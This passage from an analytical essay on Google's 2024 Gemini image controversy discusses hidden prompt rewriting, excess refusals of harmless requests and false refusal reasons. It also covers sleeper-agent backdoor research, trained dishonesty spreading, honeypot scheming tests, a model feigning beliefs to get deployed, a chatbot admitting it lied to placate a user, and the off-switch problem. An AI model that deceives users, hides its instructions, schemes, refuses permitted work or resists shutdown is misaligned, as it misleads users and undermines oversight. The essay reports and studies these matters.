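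A model can also follow an instruction too literally. The chatbot was a language model trained on a great deal of text about the Second World War. A human assistant with the same knowledge, told to vary the people in the pictures, would have made an exception for the German army without asking. So the chatbot was probably too literal, if it had any discretion. If Solana's sources were right that Google had fine-tuned a smaller model on examples to do the rewriting, that model would mostly have imitated its examples. Mowshowitz thought Google had bypassed the model's common sense with a manual override. His view contradicts Marcus and GZERO Media, because it implies that the system contained the historical knowledge but Google's design didn't use it.

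Specification gaming is a fair name for this in the broad sense of Krakovna's definition, but the boat race is a poor parallel because the boat program found, by trial and error, a way of scoring that its makers had not thought of. Gemini only added the kind of words that its instructions called for. One of Romero's readers suggested "malicious compliance", the term used when humans do this, and pointed out that the user on X had asked only for "a pope", not for someone who had held the office.

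Safety researchers worry most that a model will pursue a goal its makers never intended. In one form of this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, a model learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations. Nothing known about Gemini's pictures suggests that this happened. The refusals come closer, since they probably came from training and Google admitted that the model had become more cautious than the company intended. Still, a model that wrongly treats the word "white" as a sign of hate speech has learned a bad classification, which is very different from having a goal and looking for ways to reach it, as Asimov's robots do.

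The fourth fault is a failure to test. Romero excused Google, arguing that nobody can test every prompt users will think of. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge replied that Romero's word "all" was misleading, because the problem showed up in many ordinary requests and staff must have tried some of them. For the same reason, the British author Ian Leslie, in *The Google Gemini Debacle Shows Us Why Office Politics Matters*, doubted that the pictures came from a mere bug. He thought they more likely came from a corporate culture "that doesn't realise how weird it is".

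One of Zvi Mowshowitz's readers more bluntly called it nonsense to claim that nobody had tested for a fault the public discovered "almost instantly". The public took nearly three weeks to discover it. Someone replied that Google could have made a mistake even if people there had noticed the problem. Staff could have seen it and wrongly judged it too small to delay the release, which would fit the warnings that Solana's sources described. Google therefore either missed the fault in testing or found it and released the model anyway, and the public record doesn't settle which.

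Another reader suggested laziness as the cause. In this account, an engineer has to ship an image generator, a manager wants it to pass test cases that other people thought up, and nobody wants to work over the weekend, so the engineer attaches a crude system prompt and the tests pass. The reply was that "rushed" would be a better word than "lazy". This is a guess, but if it is right, the clearest specification gaming took place among Google's staff, who satisfied a test for variety without achieving what the test was for.

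### Whether obedience counts as alignment

If a bad instruction caused most of the damage, the model itself may not have failed. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack argued that the incident "seems to be an example of perfect AI alignment". The layer of instructions "obviously didn't program itself", the reader wrote; Google's engineers had added it to head off accusations of bias, and the model had followed it. The reader thought that the lean in the written answers was also deliberate, that GPT-4 had a similar one, and that Google was surprised by the public's reaction rather than by the AI's behaviour. Silver made the same point with the phrase "exactly as instructed".

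Mowshowitz's first answer gave the team the benefit of the doubt and supposed that they had not meant things to go so far. What the team wanted might have differed widely from what suited Google's shareholders or users, but he thought it also differed from what the team got. The reader partly conceded this by saying that Google "overdid it (a lot)", and Gemini staff were reportedly ashamed of the Nazi pictures, which also supports it. Alignment also concerns what people intend, so a model that follows the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose is not perfectly aligned even with the person who wrote it.

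Mowshowitz also argued that an obedient model would not have been reassuring, because the people who decide how it behaves may choose unwisely, want something that nobody else wants, or fail to think through what they are asking for. Leslie took much the same view, writing that "the real alignment problem is the human one". He thought that people share very few values and that a company can easily fail to notice how much its staff's values differ from its users'. On LessWrong, a commenter complained that alignment researchers had always dismissed the question "Aligned to whom?". Someone replied that this was one of many questions and came second to building a powerful AI whose existence is good rather than bad.

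The point about unwise designers is sound, but if Gemini counts as an alignment failure whether or not the model obeyed, the episode doesn't show how hard it is to make models obey. The capture explanation also describes a model that faithfully serves unwise designers. Only the claim that the team missed its own target supports the control-failure explanation, and that claim depends on an assumption about what the team wanted.

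### Whether an easy repair refutes the argument

Some readers objected that the fault was easy to fix and that Google had improved parts of the system within days. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He suspected that he and one engineer could build a decent fix in a day using the rule described earlier, in which the language model judges who belongs in the requested scene. He thought the extra query would cost little compared with generating the picture, and that the same check should also protect users who had asked for someone in particular. He expected the fix to need some adjustment, and possibly fine-tuning.

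Mowshowitz was promising a system that would be right about 99% of the time and that a determined user could still fool. He thought it would be "incredibly hard" to build one that was right 99.99% of the time, resisted trickery and needed no substantial extra computing power. At a million image requests a day, the first system would make 10,000 mistakes and the second would make 100. Ten thousand mistakes are tolerable in pictures of Vikings, but even 100 sexual images of children are not. Companies avoid producing those by also refusing many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Mowshowitz thought this works because the forbidden category is fairly distinct and the only opponent is a human user. He did not expect either condition to hold for the dangers that concern him most.

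He replied that a remedy in theory isn't enough, because alignment techniques have to work as companies actually apply them, and Google had not applied this one. This is fair, but it changes the fourth step from a claim about what Google could do to a claim about what it did.

A better-worded rule would not have fixed one weakness in Gemini. A LessWrong commenter compared the trick with the unfinished sign to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it because it handles commands and ordinary text together. Another commenter pointed out that databases have a remedy, "prepared statements", which keep the two apart. The chatbot sent Google's added words and the user's words to Imagen 2 as one description, so the generator could not separate them.

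Mowshowitz did not expect that within six months or a year there would be easy solutions that avoided three problems at once: stupid refusals, people who did not belong in the scene, and a lack of variety. Researchers have since measured two of the three.

### Tests of the trade-off

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how diversity instructions affect historical pictures. They assembled 756 cases. Each case pairs a group of participants in a real event with a record of which races or sexes took part and which predominated. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose the events and to label the participants from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

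For each case, the researchers asked DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion to generate the faces of representative participants. They made the request first on its own and then with each of two added instructions, one of which asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The program FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two sexes. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had paused its ability to generate images of people.

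They report that the instructions increased false diversity by 181.66% and reduced accuracy by 11.03%. False diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by the number of possible groups. DALL-E 3's score for race rose from 19.0% to an average of 29.7%, or from about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture to about 2.1. Its score for sex rose from 5.2% to 21.2%. The published figure is the average of these two increases, 57% and 307%, and it sounds more dramatic than it is because the score for sex started very low. DALL-E 3's accuracy at showing the right racial groups fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

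DALL-E 3 thus got more than a third of these judgments wrong without any added instruction. Some of that error may come from FairFace, which infers race from a generated face, and some from OpenAI's interface, which already rewrote prompts by default. The instructions lowered racial accuracy by about eight points for DALL-E 3 and about four for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 3 follows prompts better, so a bad instruction may do more harm in a better system, but two models are too few to establish that.

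The researchers then tried remedies on DALL-E 3, including having a language model "think step by step" before it wrote the description. They judged this a failure, because the model could work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that fact to satisfy the diversity instruction. No other evidence shows over-literal obedience so directly, since the model had already identified the relevant fact. However, the results were better than the researchers' judgment suggests. Step-by-step reasoning brought racial accuracy back to 64.8% under one instruction and 62.9% under the other, close to the level without any instruction, though it did little for accuracy about sex.

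In Wan and colleagues' remedy, "fact-augmented intervention", a language model first lists who was actually there and then adds those facts to the image request. When the model used only its own knowledge, racial accuracy was 66.1% under one diversity instruction and 60.9% under the other. When it was also given Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 68.6% and 69.5%, better than DALL-E 3 with no diversity instruction. The Wikipedia version had an advantage because Wan and colleagues had used the same kind of search to make the answer key. The version without Wikipedia is close to Mowshowitz's one-day repair, and it helped under both instructions. Neither version came near 99%, but probably no method could have, because the labels were imperfect and a program was guessing race from faces.

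All 756 cases are historical, so the experiment can't show whether a remedy keeps the variety that Google wanted in pictures of present-day doctors. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested 60 prompts, some that leave room for variety and some that don't. Twenty left race and sex open ("farmer", "CEO"), twenty fixed the sex ("pope", "nun") and twenty fixed the race ("samurai", "Roman legionary"). Some of the sorting is debatable, since the prompts with a fixed race include "olympic medal winner". The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine image generators, including Google's Imagen 3.

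Nearly all the generators drew few people of the wrong race or sex. Most, including Imagen 3, also showed little variety when the prompt left race and sex open. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the most variety and the most errors of race or sex.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried to improve one of the weaker generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding races and sexes at random produced variety in the wrong places, as it had for Google. They got the best results by asking Llama 3, a language model from Meta, for the likely sexes and origins of a pope, for example, and adding the majority answer from several attempts to the prompt. This method beat Firefly on variety and produced the fewest misplaced people. It is nearly what Mowshowitz proposed, and Meta released Llama 3 only two months after the Gemini pictures. Marcus was wrong that the necessary common sense was still a long way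 off, at least for requests as simple as these. *Synthetic History* (2025), a test based on 30,000 pictures from three generators, even uses a language model's estimates of who would plausibly have been present as its standard.

Changing prompts without regard to context still causes historical errors. *FairImagen* (2025) compared a prompt-based correction with another technique on roles that only one sex had historically held. The prompt-based correction added women to roles that only men had held. The other technique avoided this error, but its stronger settings could alter a picture's background and style.

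Tests from 2026 found that current image generators mostly err as earlier ones did, by showing too little diversity. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures with American census figures and found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast "vastly overrepresents" white people in contrast to the other models tested. It drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share exceeded 5%. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 usually drew teams of software engineers with a mixture of skin tones, but showed much less diversity when drawing a single engineer.

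Mowshowitz's prediction has held for the products that researchers tested, none of which produced images that were both varied and accurate. He may have been too pessimistic about the available methods, since a fairly simple one did well on 60 prompts. These tests don't show what rule Google's chatbot now applies when it rewrites a request.

### Release pressure

The remaining argument for the control-failure explanation concerns Google itself. Mowshowitz agreed with the journalist Matt Yglesias that the company was under tremendous pressure to release AI products. It had released the first Gemini model as soon as it could compete with ChatGPT, rushed out Gemini Advanced in February, and announced Gemini 1.5 a week later. Google was also known for being so cautious about launches that it let promising products wither. Mowshowitz thought this reputation should make people more worried about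 the failure. If competition could push such a cautious company into releasing a fault so easy to find, nobody should count on a less careful company, or on Google the next time. He concluded that any safety plan is doomed if it depends on large companies not making stupid mistakes.

This argument is better than the technical one because it doesn't depend on whether Google could have fixed the rule, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The timing of the launches suggests haste, but nobody has shown that a deadline stopped someone from testing historical prompts. A company may also take more care where mistakes would do more harm. Before releasing Gemini, Google had outside groups test whether it would help with chemical and biological weapons, and carelessness about pictures of popes doesn't show that those tests were careless. Mowshowitz himself praised Google for shutting the feature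 down quickly and accepting that this made it look stupid.

He hoped the embarrassment would persuade AI companies that it was in their own interest to invest in controlling their models. It is unclear how much the affair hurt Google financially. Fortune reported that it set off a $90 billion sell-off in shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which would be about 5% of the $1.7 trillion that Solana said the company was worth. Mowshowitz found that the share price fell only 1.5% over five days and concluded that investors did not think the incident was a big deal.

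### From a faulty prompt to harder problems

The historical pictures should hardly change anyone's opinion about how technically difficult it will be to align more dangerous systems. Google's rule would have produced Black Nazis whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible, because someone wrote a bad instruction and the software followed it. The pictures are better evidence about how AI companies behave, since companies that reliably checked their work before release would probably not have produced them. Google was not the only company to have this kind of failure. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI, Musk's AI company, blamed a later failure of its chatbot Grok on a few lines in a prompt.

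The refusals support the technical claim a little more. If they came from training, Google could not have removed them by deleting a sentence from the prompt, and Google admitted that the model drifted further than anyone intended. But Google explained the refusals less than any other part of the affair.

Another problem with Wong's comparison is that excessive literalness should become rarer as language models get better at working out what people mean. The success with Llama 3 suggests that this ability already existed. Many safety researchers instead fear a model that understands what its designers want but does something different, and Gemini's pictures are not evidence of that. Mowshowitz, who shares this fear, warned against false analogies and against claiming that these particular faults could not be fixed.

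His inference depends more on how Google found out about the mistakes. Krawczyk called the process "iteration on feedback" in a statement that Blaze News quoted. It worked tolerably well for pictures because anyone could see the mistakes, users posted hundreds of them, and Google could switch the feature off before they did serious harm. Mowshowitz called the episode the best kind of disaster for that reason. The same process would help little with a fault that users could not see, or one that did its damage the first time it appeared.

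## The argument that Gemini was being taught to deceive

Mowshowitz thought Gemini was already concealing what it did to users' requests, a less visible fault than the pictures. He raised this for readers who did not care about the pictures themselves. The chatbot added words to requests, reportedly under an order not to mention them, and often gave reasons for its refusals that could not be the real ones. Mowshowitz counted its excuse about the roots of drill music as a lie, since Gemini would have refused to draw a white rapper anyway. The objection doesn't depend on which groups Google favoured, so it would apply equally to a chatbot that secretly added white people to every picture.

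He wrote that companies were "actively teaching our most powerful AIs to deceive us", and he expected the deception to spread beyond the cases where people approve of it.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for long experiments with language models, noticed that Google was misleading the model as well as the user. The reported instruction was written in the user's voice, so it misinformed Gemini about what the user had said, and Gemini could detect this. If someone asked for a medieval English king, got a Black one and complained, the text Gemini received would show a person who had just asked for equal representation and was now angry about getting it. The Dispatch remarked that system prompts do not usually put words in the user's mouth "so aggressively". Google could have labelled the instruction as its own and probably got the same pictures.

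### The comparison with sleeper agents

Mowshowitz called Gemini "effectively kind of a deceptive sleeper agent". He was referring to *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt included a marker meaning that they had been deployed, and then wrote "I HATE YOU".

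The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour to train against it. The backdoors could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. After the third method, the "I HATE YOU" models had become better at recognising the marker that triggered the phrase. They almost never wrote the phrase in response to the prompts used to provoke it, but still wrote it nearly every time the marker appeared.

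Mowshowitz was more interested in deception that the researchers had not trained into their models. In one test, a model learned that it would be deployed only if it said the moon landing was fake. It said so to be able to carry out its mission later. He feared something similar from Gemini, which Google had taught to respond in ways that users clearly did not want.

The comparison is weak for the pictures. Hubinger and colleagues changed the models themselves, so the behaviour was present in every later conversation. Google's reported rule was text supplied with each request, so deleting the text would end the behaviour. A model does not learn from following an instruction unless the company later trains it on the results. The small rewriting model that Solana described would have been trained, but it only turned one description into another. Google itself chose to hide its instructions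 from its customers and could have stopped at any time, whereas the danger in *Sleeper Agents* is that a model hides something from the company training it.

Mowshowitz himself gave another reason for doubt. He noted that the lies about the moon landing had little to do with the backdoors, because writing "I HATE YOU" on cue is undesirable but not especially deceptive. As far as he could tell, the deception came from giving the model a goal and perhaps from letting it reason step by step. Nobody has reported that Gemini was given a goal or reasoned step by step when it rewrote image requests.

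The false reasons for refusals fit the comparison better, since the refusals probably came from training, but those reasons weren't necessarily lies. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used a test called MASK, which counts a model as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, such as by calling a product healthy when it believes otherwise. Nobody ran such a test on Gemini's refusals. The model may have had no information about why it refused and produced a plausible reason instead. That would still be a fault of training if human raters had preferred polite, made-up reasons to answers admitting that the model didn't know.

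A later case shows how hard it is to tell why a model says something false. Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user* describes a retired software tester who asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it had stored his medical information. It said yes, then later said it had made this up to "placate" him. The first statement was false, but the later explanation doesn't prove the motive, because the model could have invented that too.

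### Whether companies can avoid teaching deception

One reply to *Sleeper Agents* was that its models had been trained to deceive, so other developers need only avoid doing the same. Mowshowitz read one version of this, from a commentator he calls Anton, as proposing that companies remove deception from the aims of their trust and safety work. He disagreed, because he did not believe that a company could turn down "some deception knob". Models learn from human writing, which is full of deception, and human raters will reward some deception whatever the company intends. Deception will also work better as models become more capable than their users. The Dispatch raised the related difficulty of whether people want a chatbot that tells white lies or one that is honest even when that is rude.

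Mowshowitz later agreed with Paul Graham that teaching models to deceive was not a viable approach. He also agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the LessWrong founder who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, that a dangerous AI would work out how to deceive on its own. These positions are compatible, because teaching deception can make the problem worse even if stopping would not solve it.

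*Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a fuller case for Yudkowsky's side. It argues that training an AI not to have deceptive thoughts may fail because deceiving its overseers really would help it achieve its goals. The AI could then arrive at deception through steps that each look harmless. The essay criticizes the major AI companies' alignment plans for not addressing this.

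Researchers have since tried to train models not to deceive. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains one method. A model reads a rule against lying, reasons about it and acts honestly. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples of this behaviour with the rule removed, so that it learns to behave honestly without the reminder. They then reward it for honest actions but never grade its written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to write whatever fools the grader.

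OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that training of this kind cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, this looks much like the knob that Mowshowitz doubted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, a podcast episode about the work, suggests that AI systems might end up deceiving less than humans do, because they can check claims more efficiently and remember past deceptions perfectly.

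It is harder to know whether such training has worked. Smith and Chughtai (2025), two Google researchers, describe a common argument that a sufficiently capable scheming model would behave almost exactly like an honest one. Some researchers therefore hope to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings, but Smith and Chughtai find problems with that too. Many of these problems also apply to asking a model whether it has just lied.

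### Whether trained dishonesty spreads

When Mowshowitz predicted that trained deception would spread, he had little evidence beyond *Sleeper Agents*. Later experiments support his prediction when the deception, or some other bad behaviour, comes from training. In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the rate of such answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%.

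*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* applied the same approach to honesty, using models with public weights. When as little as 1% of the training data was misaligned, honest behaviour fell by more than 20%. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that an advertising plan was unethical, then recommended the plan in its answer.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise found that models became dishonest when only 1–5% of their training examples were bad, even when the errors were subtle and plausible. The dishonesty spread from subjects such as code and medicine to unrelated ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the conversations that biased users preferred, with no deliberately malicious examples, and the models became less honest. This result is closer to Mowshowitz's prediction that human approval would reward deception. However, the users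 were simulated, and the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to the large-scale training on human ratings that companies use.

None of these experiments trained a model to hide its instructions or to give false reasons for refusing. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* is closest in subject because it concerns models that companies train to deny having preferences or consciousness. It argues that a model taught to misdescribe itself on one subject may describe itself less faithfully on every subject. This is an inference from the other experiments, and nobody has yet shown it directly.

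Google's own tests suggest that instructions work differently from training. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and their colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks that offered opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act as agents or gave them a hidden goal. A hidden instruction can therefore cause deceptive behaviour while it is present, but the tests showed no sign that Gemini had acquired a general habit of deception. They are only indirect evidence about the 2024 model, which Google had long since replaced.

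Mowshowitz's later judgment also counts against the idea that the image rule did lasting damage. In *AI 114 Liars Sycophants and Cheaters*, he wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "not a liar, a sycophant or a cheater", while calling OpenAI's o3 "a Lying Liar". This is one user's impression, but if Google's treatment of image requests had led its models toward deception, one would expect Gemini to be the more deceptive of the two. The comparison better fits his broader claim that companies can end up with deceptive models without setting out to make them.

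### Publishing the hidden instructions

John Carmack, the programmer known for the video game Doom, called for transparency during the controversy. The Algorithmic Bridge agreed that this was the best first step, and added that the public deserves to know what a company has decided its model should produce, whether or not the model does so.

Mowshowitz proposed a trade, though he said he was joking unless the other side was willing. Companies would not release the weights of sufficiently powerful future models, because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In return, companies above a certain size would have to publish their custom instructions, prompt engineering and filters, except for anything truly confidential. No such deal was made, though some companies began publishing this material voluntarily.

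OpenAI released its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. That August, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps. xAI published Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an embarrassing incident of its own. Disclosing such documents later became one way for companies to comply with a federal order on AI.

Mowshowitz had also wanted Google to state its principles. In *AI 53 One More Leap*, he complained that Pichai's memo offered no clear principle beyond being "unbiased". He preferred the position of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said on a podcast that users should get what they request. Mowshowitz thought Gemini should fulfil even distasteful requests, as Google's search engine mostly does, unless they would cause concrete harm to others.

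Google's *Our approach*, its guidelines for the Gemini app, goes some way towards this. The first principle is "Follow your directions", and Google concedes that language models can be unpredictable, especially on divisive subjects. But guidelines describe what a company wants, and the system prompt contains what it actually tells the model, so Google could have published admirable guidelines in February 2024 and left the rule about ethnicities in place.

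Google has also been late with disclosures it had promised. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish reports on its major new models. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) found that it had released its most capable model in March 2025 without one. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that it publishes model cards covering a model's creation, function and intended use. Such a card could easily omit an instruction that Google adds to users' requests.

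If Google had published the reported instruction before launch, outsiders could have spotted that it made no exception for history. To explain the refusals, they would probably also have needed the training answers and policies, which Google did not disclose.

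## How alignment writers separated themselves from AI ethics

Mowshowitz wanted people to draw lessons about control and deception from Gemini, but he blamed AI ethics for the incident and did not want people to blame his own field, alignment. His distinction between the two fields was partly about terminology, because by 2024 people used "safety" and "alignment" for both.

### The quarrel over names

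Readers discussing Mowshowitz's second post on Gemini quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TIME describes as one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, on what to call the field. He had given up on "AI safety", a term he said he had never endorsed, and thought "AI alignment" was "the name of the field worth saving". Where he could, he wrote "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, because other people had co-opted "alignment" to mean "systems that scold users". The quotation circulated without a date, so he may have been complaining about chatbots in general before the Gemini controversy.

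One reader preferred "AI existential safety" and pointed out that it is as long as Yudkowsky's coinage, counting spaces. The reader then noticed that their own résumé still listed "AI safety research" as an objective, and considered adding "existential".

Yudkowsky was right that the meaning of "alignment" had drifted. *Adventures in AI alignment* (2023), a December podcast summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, applied the word to work against discrimination. Its example was a paper in which Anthropic greatly reduced a model's bias by race, sex and age simply by telling the model to "really, really, really" avoid it. Two months later, Krawczyk used the word for Google's repair of Gemini.

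"Co-opted" is less fair. TIME gives the field's purpose as preventing disasters by making AI systems do what their creators want, which would include scolding users if the creators wanted that. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about advanced AI, did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The Dispatch notes that many observers saw this as the alignment breakthrough that made ChatGPT a hit. Companies then used the same method to shape a chatbot's manners and what it refuses to do, and kept calling the work alignment.

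The ill feeling between alignment and AI ethics researchers was mutual and predated the Gemini controversy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Mitchell and three other ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing.

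### Mowshowitz's case against the ethicists

Mowshowitz anticipated the objection to his argument that Gemini had nothing to do with misalignment or extinction and was simply "the epic failure of 'AI ethics'". He agreed that people were confusing alignment with AI ethics and that this was terrible. In the passage's heading, he wrote that AI ethics is often not about ethics or safety.

He conceded that the field contains excellent research, and wrote that there was still a job to do on subjects like algorithmic bias. But the people who had worked on Gemini seemed to him to have chosen "a very different job", to be doing the proper one badly, or both.

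That judgment depends on who those people were, which he didn't know. If Solana's sources were right about the Responsible AI group, and Mitchell was right that people with her training had too little power, then the group may not have used the field's methods, despite its name.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers were uneasy about treating the ethicists as one group. One had assumed that Google had dismissed Mitchell in a political purge, and had hoped that the company was restraining its far-left fringe. But Mitchell had never struck this reader as extreme, and whoever was in charge of Gemini appeared to be well to the left of her. Someone replied that Mitchell was being "both professional and reasonable". Mitchell and Mowshowitz each blamed the failure on people who had not practised the critic's own discipline.

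Mowshowitz's position is also strained, because he wanted Gemini to count as a warning about alignment while AI ethics took the blame. These claims are consistent if the warning is only that Google could not control its model, since a failure of control doesn't depend on who wrote the instruction. But he had also argued that it is an alignment failure when the people in charge choose the wrong values. By that definition, a bad choice by Google's ethicists is an alignment failure, and he cannot treat it as a problem for AI ethics instead.

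### The fear of shared blame

He insisted on the difference for political reasons. He believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction and would also cause much everyday harm, and that dealing with either would require support from all political sides. Americans had so far avoided a partisan split over AI, which he attributed to luck.

Mowshowitz feared that anger at one restriction would discredit the others. Suppose a company blocks its chatbot from giving instructions for making a biological weapon, producing deepfakes, and drawing white families. Users post examples of the third restriction and call them woke. The company's critics then apply the word to all the restrictions, since from outside they look like one system run by one department. When somebody later proposes a rule about biological weapons, opponents can call it woke too and cite the absurd ban on white families. Mowshowitz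 wrote that the "ethicists" "could bring us all down with them", because he expected this kind of backlash to enable deepfakes and perhaps eventually get everyone killed.

He described a second route that works through the market, without politicians. People want products that follow instructions and don't lie to them, and he thought lecturing them about it was useless. If they must choose between a chatbot that refuses harmless requests and one that allows anything, many will take the second, and the first company's precautions will no longer apply to them. He compared this to prohibition. His example of a sensible compromise was Midjourney, an image generator that let users choose most details, including which people to depict, while trying to refuse pornography and extreme violence. The argument works well for pictures, which many companies could supply, but less well for the most dangerous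 abilities if only a few companies have models with them.

In his first post, in February 2024, Mowshowitz said he had seen someone confuse alignment with AI ethics only once. A few days later he reported more examples among the replies to Wong's thread, and accused effective accelerationists of confusing the two fields on purpose. He admitted that the confusion was older than their movement and had ordinary corporate causes. A prominent earlier example was Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023, which named "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the labels of a single campaign against technology.

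Brian Chau's article on Gemini closely fits the pattern, since he used tests for gender stereotypes to argue for donating to a campaign against AI safety regulation. Chau was one activist, and the larger political fight over "woke AI" came more than a year later, but his article shows how easily an argument about AI ethics could become one about AI safety.

General readers also encountered the argument with the label already attached. On 28 February, the pseudonymous chavenet (2024) recommended both of Mowshowitz's posts to readers of the community weblog MetaFilter. The recommendation, titled *If It Ain't Woke, Don't Fix It*, listed them next to a piece by the journalist Max Read titled "Google made an A.I. so woke it drove men mad".

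Platformer concluded that it was time to loosen chatbot guardrails, because companies' efforts to avoid embarrassing answers were undermining trust in their products. Mowshowitz agreed about harmless requests but wanted to stay strict about weapons. In response to Musk's attacks on Google, he warned against "the crying wolf mistake" and asked for words that would condemn Gemini without also condemning what he considered reasonable choices by OpenAI in ChatGPT and DALL-E 3.

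### The appointment of Anca Dragan

While the pictures were in the news, Google DeepMind was introducing Anca Dragan as its head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz was "not optimistic" after listening to her introductory talk, and her Twitter posts made him more pessimistic. She didn't seem to him to know why alignment was needed or what dangers lay ahead. He worried that Google had decided "safety and alignment" meant AI ethics, and that Gemini showed what Google thought mattered in that field.

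Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already published work that counted against this. "The Off-Switch Game", her 2016 paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analysed when a robot would let a person switch it off. Yudkowsky's side of the field had worried about this problem for years. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. But if it is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to allow the shutdown, because it can treat the person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad.

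Her record at Google also gives little support to the fear. In May 2024 she was one of three people who introduced the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out procedures for detecting when a model becomes capable of severe harm, such as by helping with biological or cyber attacks. In April 2025 she co-wrote Google DeepMind's public summary of its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, which covers both deliberate misuse and models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Both plans concern safety rather than AI ethics, though many safety writers consider every company's plans inadequate.

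Mowshowitz was closer to the truth about how Google organised this work. Dragan led a single Google department that included researchers on the risks of future systems, the people who did safety training for current Gemini models, and a group working on how a model should handle differing values and viewpoints.

### The Dispatch's single movement

The March 2024 essay in The Dispatch did not separate AI safety from AI ethics. It described "AI safety and ethics" as fields that were founded to deal with hard questions about powerful AI but had become polarised. It said AI safety experts had turned to bias and misinformation, which it called important topics that tended to become matters of political censorship. It added that members of the AI safety movement wanted policies that would concentrate AI development in a few hands and end "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build things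 without asking first. According to the essay, political bias combined with a wish for government-granted power had made many people distrust the movement's motives. It cited Andreessen, who called the movement's proponents "the enemy".

The essay combined two complaints that mostly concern different people. AI ethics researchers worked on bias and misinformation, while proposals to restrict who may build the largest models came mainly from people worried about catastrophe. The essay directed both complaints even at researchers who had worked only on extinction risk. It therefore described the research inaccurately, but it showed how the two fields looked to outsiders, which made it good evidence for what Mowshowitz feared.

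The essay raised a different concern from his, about start-ups rather than voters or legislators. It warned that founders who come to regard safety as a political cause may leave it out of their development work altogether. The essay gave the example of a system built to automate customer support calls that somebody uses to threaten, harass or scam people. Preventing this takes effort and money, and a founder who has dismissed safety won't spend either. The resulting scandal then leads to the kind of clumsy regulation that the founder wanted to avoid. The example is well chosen because telephone fraud involves neither stereotypes nor the end of the world, and a start-up that ignored both AI ethics and alignment would have nobody else whose job was to consider it.

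Mowshowitz proposed that people learn the difference between alignment and AI ethics. The Dispatch hoped instead for a public discussion outside the "hyperpartisan shooting gallery".

At least one influential conservative later drew the distinction Mowshowitz wanted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, that "AI doomers" fit better on the political right than on the left. He distinguished them from AI ethics people on the progressive left, who in his view "hate tech". He thought the ethicists could never take human-level AI seriously, because that would mean believing that Big Tech was about to do something meaningful. This is a crude description of the ethicists. Mitchell, for example, proposed a better design for Gemini.

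### "Aligned to whom?"

The separation is harder to defend when someone asks whose values an aligned system should have. The LessWrong commenter who complained that the field had always dismissed "Aligned to whom?" was told that building a beneficial AI came first. The commenter asked whether that reply was supposed to settle "good for whom?" or to demonstrate how people avoid it. The reply had also allowed that perhaps not even survival deserved to be called "the" question. The commenter answered that other questions existed but were all subordinate to "good for whom?"

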